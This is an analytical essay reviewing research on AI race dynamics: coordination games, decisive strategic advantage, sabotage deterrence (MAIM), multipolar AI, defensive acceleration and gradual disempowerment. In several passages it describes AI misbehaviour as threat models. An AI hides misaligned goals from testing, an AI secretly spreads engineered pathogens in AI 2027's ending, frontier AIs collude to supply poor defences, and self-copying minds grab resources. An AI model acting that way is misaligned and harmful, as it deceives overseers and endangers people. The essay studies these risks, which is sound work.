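The teams in this model also choose only once, which affects the result on information. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can stop at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, one can stop expecting the other to follow, and neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit from continuing. If each learns very slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes stable, and disaster is then certain. When each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm can wait for its rival to stop first.

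These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing how strong a rival is can encourage risk-taking, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes restraint safer. Inspectors would probably reveal some information of both kinds.

### Five conditions for a coordination failure

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) offers a more general test. It claims that a coordination failure resists ordinary remedies if five conditions all hold, and that breaking any one of them opens a way out. This is a preliminary working paper by a single author, written with AI assistance, but its claim is clear enough to check. Dasdan thinks AI meets all five conditions, though it fits some better than others.

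| Condition | Meaning | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent actors | Nobody can solve the problem alone | Good, though few actors are at the frontier |
| A two-way choice with effects on others | Each either restrains or seeks an advantage that harms the rest | Good on the harm, but actors can also choose how fast to go |
| Dominance | Seeking advantage pays more whatever the others do | Only if the shared danger is small, or leaders think it is |
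| Collective loss | Everybody prefers joint restraint to a joint race | Probably good, unless somebody is confident of winning |
| Enforcement difficulty | Nobody can reliably detect or punish cheating | Partial, and dependent on verification |

Dasdan's defence of collective loss undermines dominance, the condition that fails in the assurance game. A country that expects to win might prefer the race to joint restraint. Dasdan replies that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, so the expected value of winning is negative. If that is right, a country whose rival is holding back has no reason to race, and racing is no longer its dominant choice. Both conditions hold in the first payoff table only because the shared cost is below 2.

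Dasdan also has a fallback argument that avoids this problem. Leaders who dismiss the risk of catastrophe would still lose from a race, because countries would duplicate research and bid against each other for talent. These leaders could therefore be in a true prisoner's dilemma, which means the governments that fear AI least would find it hardest to escape the race.

Dasdan makes a similar mistake in listing bank runs as an example of dominance. A depositor gains by withdrawing only if others might withdraw too, which makes bank runs an assurance problem. Deposit insurance largely solved it by removing the reason to panic.

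Dasdan calls verification impossible because developers can copy software instantly and train models in secret, but also accepts that controls on advanced chips could in theory enforce limits until more efficient algorithms weaken them. This supports only the weaker claim that enforcement is difficult and perhaps temporary. The number of actors is also less of a problem than it seems, because Dasdan places a security rivalry between two states at the easy end of the paper's scale of severity.

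Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier talks on weapons governance. The behaviour of two states at war is weak evidence about two that are at peace and trade heavily. One development that Dasdan says would refute the argument is a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months that major developers join. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is far shorter.

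### The arithmetic of joint consent

Even governments that want an agreement may fail to reach one if there are enough of them. Suppose a framework needs the consent of all *n* parties, and each agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% for two parties, 33% for five and 11% for ten. For ten parties to have an 80% chance of reaching agreement, each would have to be about 98% likely to agree.

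Assuming independence is unrealistic because governments watch one another and react to the same events. For example, a frightening AI accident might be as likely as not, with each party agreeing with probability 0.95 if it happens and 0.65 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all five agree rises to 44%, and for ten it rises from 11% to 31%. When parties tend to agree or refuse together, assuming independence understates the chance that all of them agree. If they always made the same decision, that chance would be 80% however many there were.

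Assuming independence can also make agreement look too likely. A state may become less willing to sign as others join, because it can demand more concessions as the last holdout. In an assurance game, each signature makes the next one easier, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state still does better by racing even if everyone else has signed. On balance, the assumption is probably too pessimistic for AI, since the main powers share the fear of a disaster and each would hesitate to sign without the other. The size of the error is a guess, as is the figure of 0.8.

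The result also depends on who counts as necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any of these could build a dangerous system, the least cautious one would decide the outcome for everyone. Most probably could not afford to build one, which keeps *n* much smaller for now. But a government is not really a single party. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a US administration faces an election every four years, which may favour short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

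### Whether fear changes the game

The main objection to this view is that states have sometimes cooperated against their short-term incentives, for instance on nuclear and biological weapons, and that a shared danger gives them a selfish reason to do so again. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks war between great powers and loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. They call this a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a state's own interest because it makes the opponent more likely to race too.

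*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely disaster must be for each side to prefer a mutual pause to building superintelligence alone. Nothing changes if nobody builds it, but a side that builds it alone either wins the race or loses control of the superintelligence, which is a disaster for both sides. Each side prefers the pause when the chance of disaster exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The threshold does not depend on how much a country would hate to lose the race, because a country that builds while its rival pauses cannot lose to it.

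According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. On those estimates, a pause could be stable if a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter objected that winning may be worth far more than this assumes. For example, a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a lot of risk to get it soon.

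*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a different model, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Under its formulas, a mutual pause between two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced, because its own caution leaves some chance that a safe project wins. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, the laggard joins a pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. This result counts against the hope that a large US lead would make agreement with China easier.

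The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It argues that fear is already rising, citing public polls, expert statements, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but not of a willingness to give anything up. Dasdan points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered thousands of signatures but did not lead to a pause.

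Restraint may be the path of least effort, even without a treaty, if the risk is high enough and everyone knows it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. At low levels of risk, the firms race. At high levels, racing is no longer stable, and the leader voluntarily slows down to let safety research catch up. In between, racing and slowing down are both stable. The model is about profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

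That result is probably the best reason to doubt that incentives alone lead to fracture, but it depends on rivals seeing each other's progress. AI companies keep their newest models internal for a time before release, and the longer they wait, the larger the lead they can build before rivals respond. The result also depends on the leaders judging the danger similarly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues think that even a shared fear would produce cooperation only if the United States and China had robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. Governments would have to deliberately build these systems, which racing does not require.

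## The view that one power, or AI itself, would take over instead

Even without coordination, the world may not fracture, or may stay fractured for only months. Many people who expect AI to automate AI research think a contest between several powers would end quickly, either because one power would overpower the rest or because all of them would lose control of the AI they had built.

The argument for this view starts with a company that automates AI research. Its small lead grows until the company, or the government that controls it, has a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever has that advantage then uses it, because a rival that kept working on AI would eventually gain the same power. Everyone can see this coming, so they all hurry, which makes it more likely that AI escapes human control before anyone wins.

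Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways an AGI race can end. An agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, a party must both build AGI first and keep everyone else from building it. Rivals would realise this and try to seize or destroy the leading project.

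A fractured world could come from the last of these endings, in which several powers reach advanced AI at about the same time. Keep The Future Human discusses this ending only briefly. It argues that either the developers lose control, because a race leaves no time for careful work, or they keep control and "that looks like war again". But the Cold War was also a standoff between hostile powers with extremely destructive weapons, and it did not end in a war between them. The argument therefore depends on showing why AI powers could not also avoid war, and the usual reason given is the speed of an intelligence explosion.

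### How a small lead could become decisive

Some AI developers expect an early lead to grow. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Suppose a rival is seven months behind, and the leader's research becomes ten times as fast once AI does all of it. In the seven months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old pace. Even if the rival then speeds up just as much, it will still be seven months behind, with far more progress in each month than before. At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, a seven-month lag equals only about 13 months of progress at the old pace.

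The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Research could keep accelerating, or it could slow down as good ideas become harder to find and limited computing power delays experiments. Nobody knows how many years of progress it would take to overpower a nuclear-armed state. But the calculation shows how much copying matters. A rival that copied every advance within a month would be behind by ten months of progress at the old pace, rather than 70.

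*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* finds it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to secure their position. This is reasonable but not certain. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, though that monopoly may have fallen short of a decisive advantage. In one of the essay's own stories, a government gives up its power voluntarily. On the other hand, a group with a decisive advantage could secure its position without conquest by disabling rival AI projects, which would be easier to justify at home, especially as a safety measure.

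Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2026 that haste makes loss of control more likely because some failures stay hidden (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to, so its developers could not rely on testing to find the problem. Safety work also takes time and computing power, and Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence while going as fast as possible. He thinks that under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

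### One author's probabilities

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* quantifies this view by estimating the probabilities of three stable outcomes. The first is that one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls the future. The second is that no nation holds such an advantage until at least the end of this century. The third is an existential catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. The probabilities come from the author's personal guesses about what the leading project will attempt and how often each kind of attempt avoids catastrophe.

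| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted and avoids catastrophe | Attempted and ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by one power | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% | 1/2, or 50% |
| An order with several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% | 1/12, or about 8% |

Most of the 58% chance of catastrophe comes from bids for dominance. The author thinks these are more dangerous because they reward cutting corners on safety and leave more room for misuse.

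The results depend heavily on the guesses. If the leading project had only a one-third chance of trying for dominance, with everything else unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42% and the chance of ending up with several powers would rise to 50%. If bids for dominance were as safe as the alternative, one power would be the most likely outcome, at 50%.

The calculation also gives a bid for dominance only two possible results, success or catastrophe. A bid could also fail without catastrophe, because rivals sabotage it or catch up, and leave several powers with no agreement between them. That is probably the most direct route to a fractured world, and the table omits it. The 25% doesn't cover it either, because the world doesn't stay fractured in any of the essay's multipolar stories.

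The author does allow for temporary arrangements, such as a moratorium or a standoff based on sabotage, but doesn't expect them to delay superintelligence by more than "a few decades". A fractured world could easily last 20 years within that limit, and governments would have to plan for it even if it is a brief transition in the long run.

### AI 2027 and what its authors have said since

AI 2027, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is probably the best-known version of this view. One of its endings is human extinction and the other is an irreversible concentration of power, so neither leaves a lasting balance between independent powers. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* compares the first ending to a story in which a project rushes, neglects alignment and builds an AI that takes over. It compares the second to a story in which other countries discover the leading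 project, accept token concessions and underestimate the danger until it is too late.

Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, a little later than the scenario's title suggests. He has not become more sceptical about where AI is heading, and says that within a couple of years developers overcame every barrier that was supposed to stop deep learning. His team now proposes a verified slowdown between the United States and China.

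A delay of a year or two weakens the argument only slightly, because the argument depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research. But the delay could change the outcome if rivals used the time to catch up or governments used it to negotiate.

### How far followers trail leaders

Current measurements suggest that China is months behind the United States in AI, but they differ on how many. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model to top that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

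The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, down from 15% earlier in the year. But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A percentage gap in scores is also a poor measure of how many months behind a model is, because a few points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. In April 2026 the US standards institute NIST looked at a wider range of abilities and put an earlier DeepSeek model about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

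By late November the gap between US and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that it could reach nine months. On one widely used index, the leading US model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47, although a recent change in method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

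Many of China's best models are open-weight, so comparisons between open and closed models are also relevant. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth. Tests that developers choose themselves deserve even more caution. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

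A lead of four to nine months has not been decisive so far. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney cite the small gap as a reason to doubt that either state could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that fully automated AI research could leave its rivals far behind. Both could be right, because today's gap indicates which state would probably start an intelligence explosion first, but not how far ahead that state would get.

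No one seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer from any of them.

### Whether rivals can copy or steal the lead

Followers keep up partly by learning from the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo as thinking that Chinese progress "largely piggybacks" on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. One way to learn from a leader is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Many people believe Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, though several of those companies deny it.

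Distillation needs access to the better model, and US companies are restricting that access. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning steps that their models write before answering. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these changes. A company could also use its best model only for its own research, which would leave outsiders unable to distil it. Followers could therefore lose the ability to copy the leading models during an intelligence explosion, when they would need it most.

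Theft would still be possible. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", and a state that stole the weights of an automated researcher would get the result of years of work at once. But it would need chips to run many copies. Chinese companies have rented chips in other Asian countries, but the United States has tightened its rules on this, and the developer Zhipu has reportedly had to delay releases. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power might have equally good automated researchers but far fewer of them.

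Followers can also make advances of their own. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less money and equipment than American developers used. DeepSeek credited this partly to better algorithms. If progress depends on ideas like these, a lead in chips gives the leader less protection. But better algorithms might help the leader even more, because it could run them on more hardware.

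### Factories and nuclear weapons

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a sudden leap to dominance is unlikely. Even if an AI designs a superior weapon, someone still has to build it. Researchers must validate discoveries and factories must make goods, so many of the advantages will take years to arrive. He also expects uneven progress, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, such as biology and strategic decision-making, where cause and effect are too complicated for intelligence alone to bring quick results. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on all the others.

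This is the best reason to think several powers would survive an intelligence explosion, but it applies more to missile defences and drone fleets, which need factories, than to cyberattacks, which need almost none. Hendrycks and Khoja also think no single weapon matters as much as the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else. A leader with that ability could pull ahead even if each weapon took a year to produce, unless its rivals acted during that year.

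Nuclear weapons make military dominance very hard to achieve. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear power would have to find and disable nearly all of its weapons, including missiles on submarines, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. A few surviving weapons could destroy several of the attacker's cities. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might overcome this through better missile defence, cyberattacks or something nobody has thought of. That is possible, but a government would need great confidence in its AI to take that risk. Economic dominance would avoid the problem, but it would take longer because it depends more on physical production.

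Nuclear weapons also make it dangerous for a country to get close to a decisive advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which intelligence officials tell a president that a rival is within three months of being able to disable the country's nuclear forces. A government that believed this might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A bid for dominance could therefore end in a nuclear war that nobody wins.

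### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rivals might prevent such a bid by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this standoff, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM the sabotage comes first, so a state does not need to survive an attack and strike back, or even know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is feasible because frontier AI has fragile supply chains and needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

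Proponents of MAIM want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, so that small acts of sabotage serve as warnings before large ones. They also want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate and develop ways to inspect one another's data centres. Simple forms of MAIM need no new treaty, so states could rely on them even in a fractured world. But proponents want MAIM to hold for some years until states can move to a more stable system with verification.

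*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence for now, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and others must be able to state the line clearly and see when someone crosses it. They must also be believably able and willing to carry out their threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Finally, the rival must take potential losses and gains into account when deciding what to do.

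The hardest problem is where to draw the red line. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs, but automation increases gradually. A company might automate 60% of its research, then 70%, then 80%, without any step that clearly justified an attack. Once automation was complete, there might be little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between full automation and superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. But a rival may not notice a change in how a company does research, whereas a power cut is hard to miss.

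*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, warns that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a push towards superintelligence and attack. A state could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a new algorithm that needs no unusual number of chips. Each side would know that the other might strike on poor evidence, which gives both a reason to strike first. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out a circularity. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the sabotage.

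Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would fear and misread each other anyway. But a doctrine that commits both sides to attack at some uncertain point could turn a misreading into a war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Sabotage may also be too weak to stop a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that believed superintelligence would bring world dominance might carry on despite the delays. To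 deter it, rivals would have to threaten other things it values, which could easily lead to a wider war.

Delay could still affect whether a fractured world lasts. MIRI mentions tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI more slowly, and the situation was stable. Games are weak evidence, but the result suggests that sabotage could keep several powers competing without a treaty, at least if it slowed the leader more than the followers.

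Researchers at RAND propose protecting AI projects instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and defends its data centres and prepares society for AI-related accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new weapons. RAND has also argued that a country which lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it coped better with the damage AI causes. On that view, a country can survive coming second, so its government has less reason to gamble on winning or to attack a rival that seems about to win.

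This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A country that started to protect its data centres might therefore provoke an attack before it finished, even if it only wanted to be safe.

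## The view that a world of many AI powers is acceptable or better

Most plans to prevent a fractured world would give more power to a leading state or an international body. Some people think concentrating power is the greater danger and would rather live with many AI powers. They variously argue that this could be safe because having many powers protects against tyranny, because better defensive technology could keep the peace, or because AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. All three arguments depend on how hard it is to do damage compared with preventing it.

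### Protection against tyranny

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, accepts that many AI powers would be dangerous. Tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons could spread, individual AIs could keep attempting takeovers, and rivals could get stuck in races that none of them wants. But the essay argues that people study these risks closely and neglect the risks of central control. A single authority could lock in its own values and stagnate, and it would attract ruthless people because whoever reached the top would control everything. It would also be a single target for attack or extortion. Fewer outsiders would test its systems, so a deceptive AI could more easily fool everyone.

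These are good objections to a world authority without checks, but weaker ones to a treaty between independent states, which would leave several centres of power in place.

A reader commenting on the essay adds that having several AIs at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also that at least one is badly aligned. This would be true, for example, if each AI independently had a 70% chance of being aligned.

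| Number of frontier AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least one is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

Having many AIs is a great improvement if one aligned AI can stop a hostile one, but a disaster if one hostile AI can do irreparable damage. The commenter suggests that people too weak to defeat a superintelligence could still tip the balance in a conflict between two of them. Real AIs would not be independent, though, because developers use similar methods and learn from one another's models. If the AIs all succeeded or failed together, every row of the table would match the first.

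### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that a plural world could survive if attack were much easier than defence. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects such a world to go through a war of all against all and end with rule by the strongest. He therefore wants protective technologies to advance faster than harmful ones, an approach he calls d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He also wants these protections to work without relying on good people or good AIs being in charge.

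Buterin's most detailed example is disease. In AI 2027's darker ending, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then triggers them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) replies that better air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that to one or fewer and the outbreak would die out. But Buterin's range is 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would still spread. He thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't promise that the defences would stop it completely.

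Buterin states three conditions for such defences to work. Physical security must be in the hands of local authorities that the leading AI does not control. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He expects the second-strongest AI to help build the defences, so it can't be too far behind the strongest. This is why he wants AI capabilities to spread and worries about US companies racing to beat China.

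AIs would be designing most of the defences, so if the best AIs colluded, they could supply poor designs or none at all. Buterin also agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, as could happen in an intelligence explosion. So d/acc is a plan for making a plural world safer, but it needs something else to keep the world plural.

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* (2025) announced two scenarios, one in which d/acc succeeds by 2035 and one about AI tools that have little ability to act on their own. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts and collecting several rounds of feedback. In the d/acc scenario, coordination technologies, rather than central direction, drive progress in science, government and infrastructure. The institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions, and posted forecasting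 questions about their milestones. Buterin was among the 13 people who contributed to the d/acc scenario, so it develops his idea more than it tests it.

### Software flaws as a test case

Software security is the best available test of the balance between attack and defense, because both sides already use the same AI to look for flaws. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and the number of such discoveries stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic then declined to release a newer model, Mythos, to the public, but this did little to keep the ability from spreading. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, notes that a UK government institute found an already public OpenAI model comparable,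 and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

Buterin expects developers to scan their software for flaws with AI before every release, and thinks this will eventually favour defence strongly wherever security really matters. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an AI scan finds 90 of them. If only an attacker has the scanner, the attacker gets 90 ways in. If the developer scans first and fixes those 90, 10 remain. An attacker who then uses the same scanner finds none of the 10 if the scanner always misses the same flaws, or about nine if each scan has an independent 90% chance of finding each flaw.

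One remaining flaw may still be enough for an attacker, so it also helps to build systems in which a single break-in achieves little. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core that allows each component only the access it needs, with mathematical proofs that the components stay isolated. If an attacker must get through three barriers and has a 10% chance at each, the chance of passing all three is 0.1%, provided the barriers have no weakness in common.

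The developer's advantage also shrinks once a product is in use, because attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody installs the fix. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think defence will probably win eventually, and sooner for phones and browsers, which are easy to patch. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to patch, so there may be a few years of constant hacks first. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, is more worried about those years. He thinks attacks will grow exponentially and defenders will have to keep increasing their spending at the same rate, though he hopes AI-driven defences will eventually restore a balance.

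Hostile governments could make this period longer. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret to use them, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes that the US National Security Agency disclose the ones it knows of in American companies' products. But rival states often run the same software, so a government that discloses a flaw also protects its rivals and loses a way to spy on them. Without an agreement, each government has a reason to wait for its rivals to disclose first.

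Defending software successfully would not guarantee success in other domains. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) points out that defenders must obey the law while a hostile AI need not, and that losing one critical domain could cause the whole defence to fail. If defenders had a 95% chance of holding each of five domains, independently, they would have only a 77% chance of holding all five. Strength in one domain can sometimes make up for weakness in another, but secure computers would not protect people from a biological virus.

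### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much less upheaval. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they consider the median outcome without attaching probabilities. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and reduces the policy advice to improving resilience and promoting diffusion, meaning the spread of AI into actual use.

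*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between what a model can do on a test and what people can do with it. Velikov's summary of the same name describes the essay's view that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. Firms can control AI by auditing and monitoring it, limiting its access and building in fail-safes. The essay predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. This view therefore depends less than d/acc does on defence having an advantage over attack. Defence only has to keep up with uses of AI that spread gradually, and society can strengthen it as problems appear.

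Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather build resilience. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists their four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking measures that help however AI develops, and taking measures that assume people stay in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of AI risk are a poor basis for drastic policies because they lack the kind of data insurers use to set prices.

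METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic counts somewhat against this view but does not refute it, since better models can still take years to change how a hospital or a tax office works. The software example raises a more specific problem, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while an airline has to test a security update before installing it. Slow diffusion gives society time to adapt, but it also delays defences and may not delay attackers.

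*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They also don't claim that a fractured world with several superintelligences would be safe. Their view of many AI powers therefore gives little reassurance to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because that person disagrees with them about what AI will be.

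### How competition could erode human control

Good defences protect people from attack, but people could also lose control of their societies without being attacked. *Competitive erosion* is the gradual loss of human control or welfare that happens when those who give up more of it outcompete the rest. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate their managers as well as their workers. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, too quickly for people to follow, and form what he calls a production web. Eventually it uses up or destroys resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. No single AI is responsible, and if one company refused to automate, another would take its place.

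A small difference in growth is enough to cause this. Suppose two companies start out the same size, but one lets AI approve its contracts and grows by 15% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the second company has only 14% of their combined business. Its managers may have been right that human approval was safer, but most of the business is now done without it. Investors might not let them continue for that long.

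Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI does the work and generates most tax revenue, the government has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Citizens could still vote, but AI companies would have more money to influence elections and public opinion. Losing influence in one area would then make it harder for people to keep influence in the others.

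Fracture makes this harder to reverse. A government might want to tax AI companies heavily to support people who have lost their jobs, or require human officers to approve military decisions, but it would have to worry that its rival was doing neither. Aligning each AI with its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners are under the same pressure.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) aims this objection at d/acc. It grants that early superintelligences are fairly kind, that defences stop sudden takeovers, and that an agreement protects the Earth. Its author still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and any that try to take as many resources as possible will leave more descendants, so the early AIs could become a minority even if they stayed kind. A lineage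 that began as one mind in a million and doubled relative to the rest every month would make up about half the population in 20 months.

The essay calls this a moderately confident guess. The later steps are speculative because they assume minds that can copy themselves freely, competition for scarce resources, and no coalition strong enough to stop the greediest. The earlier steps, in which firms and governments come to need people less, require much weaker assumptions, which makes them more worrying.

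### Replies to the erosion argument

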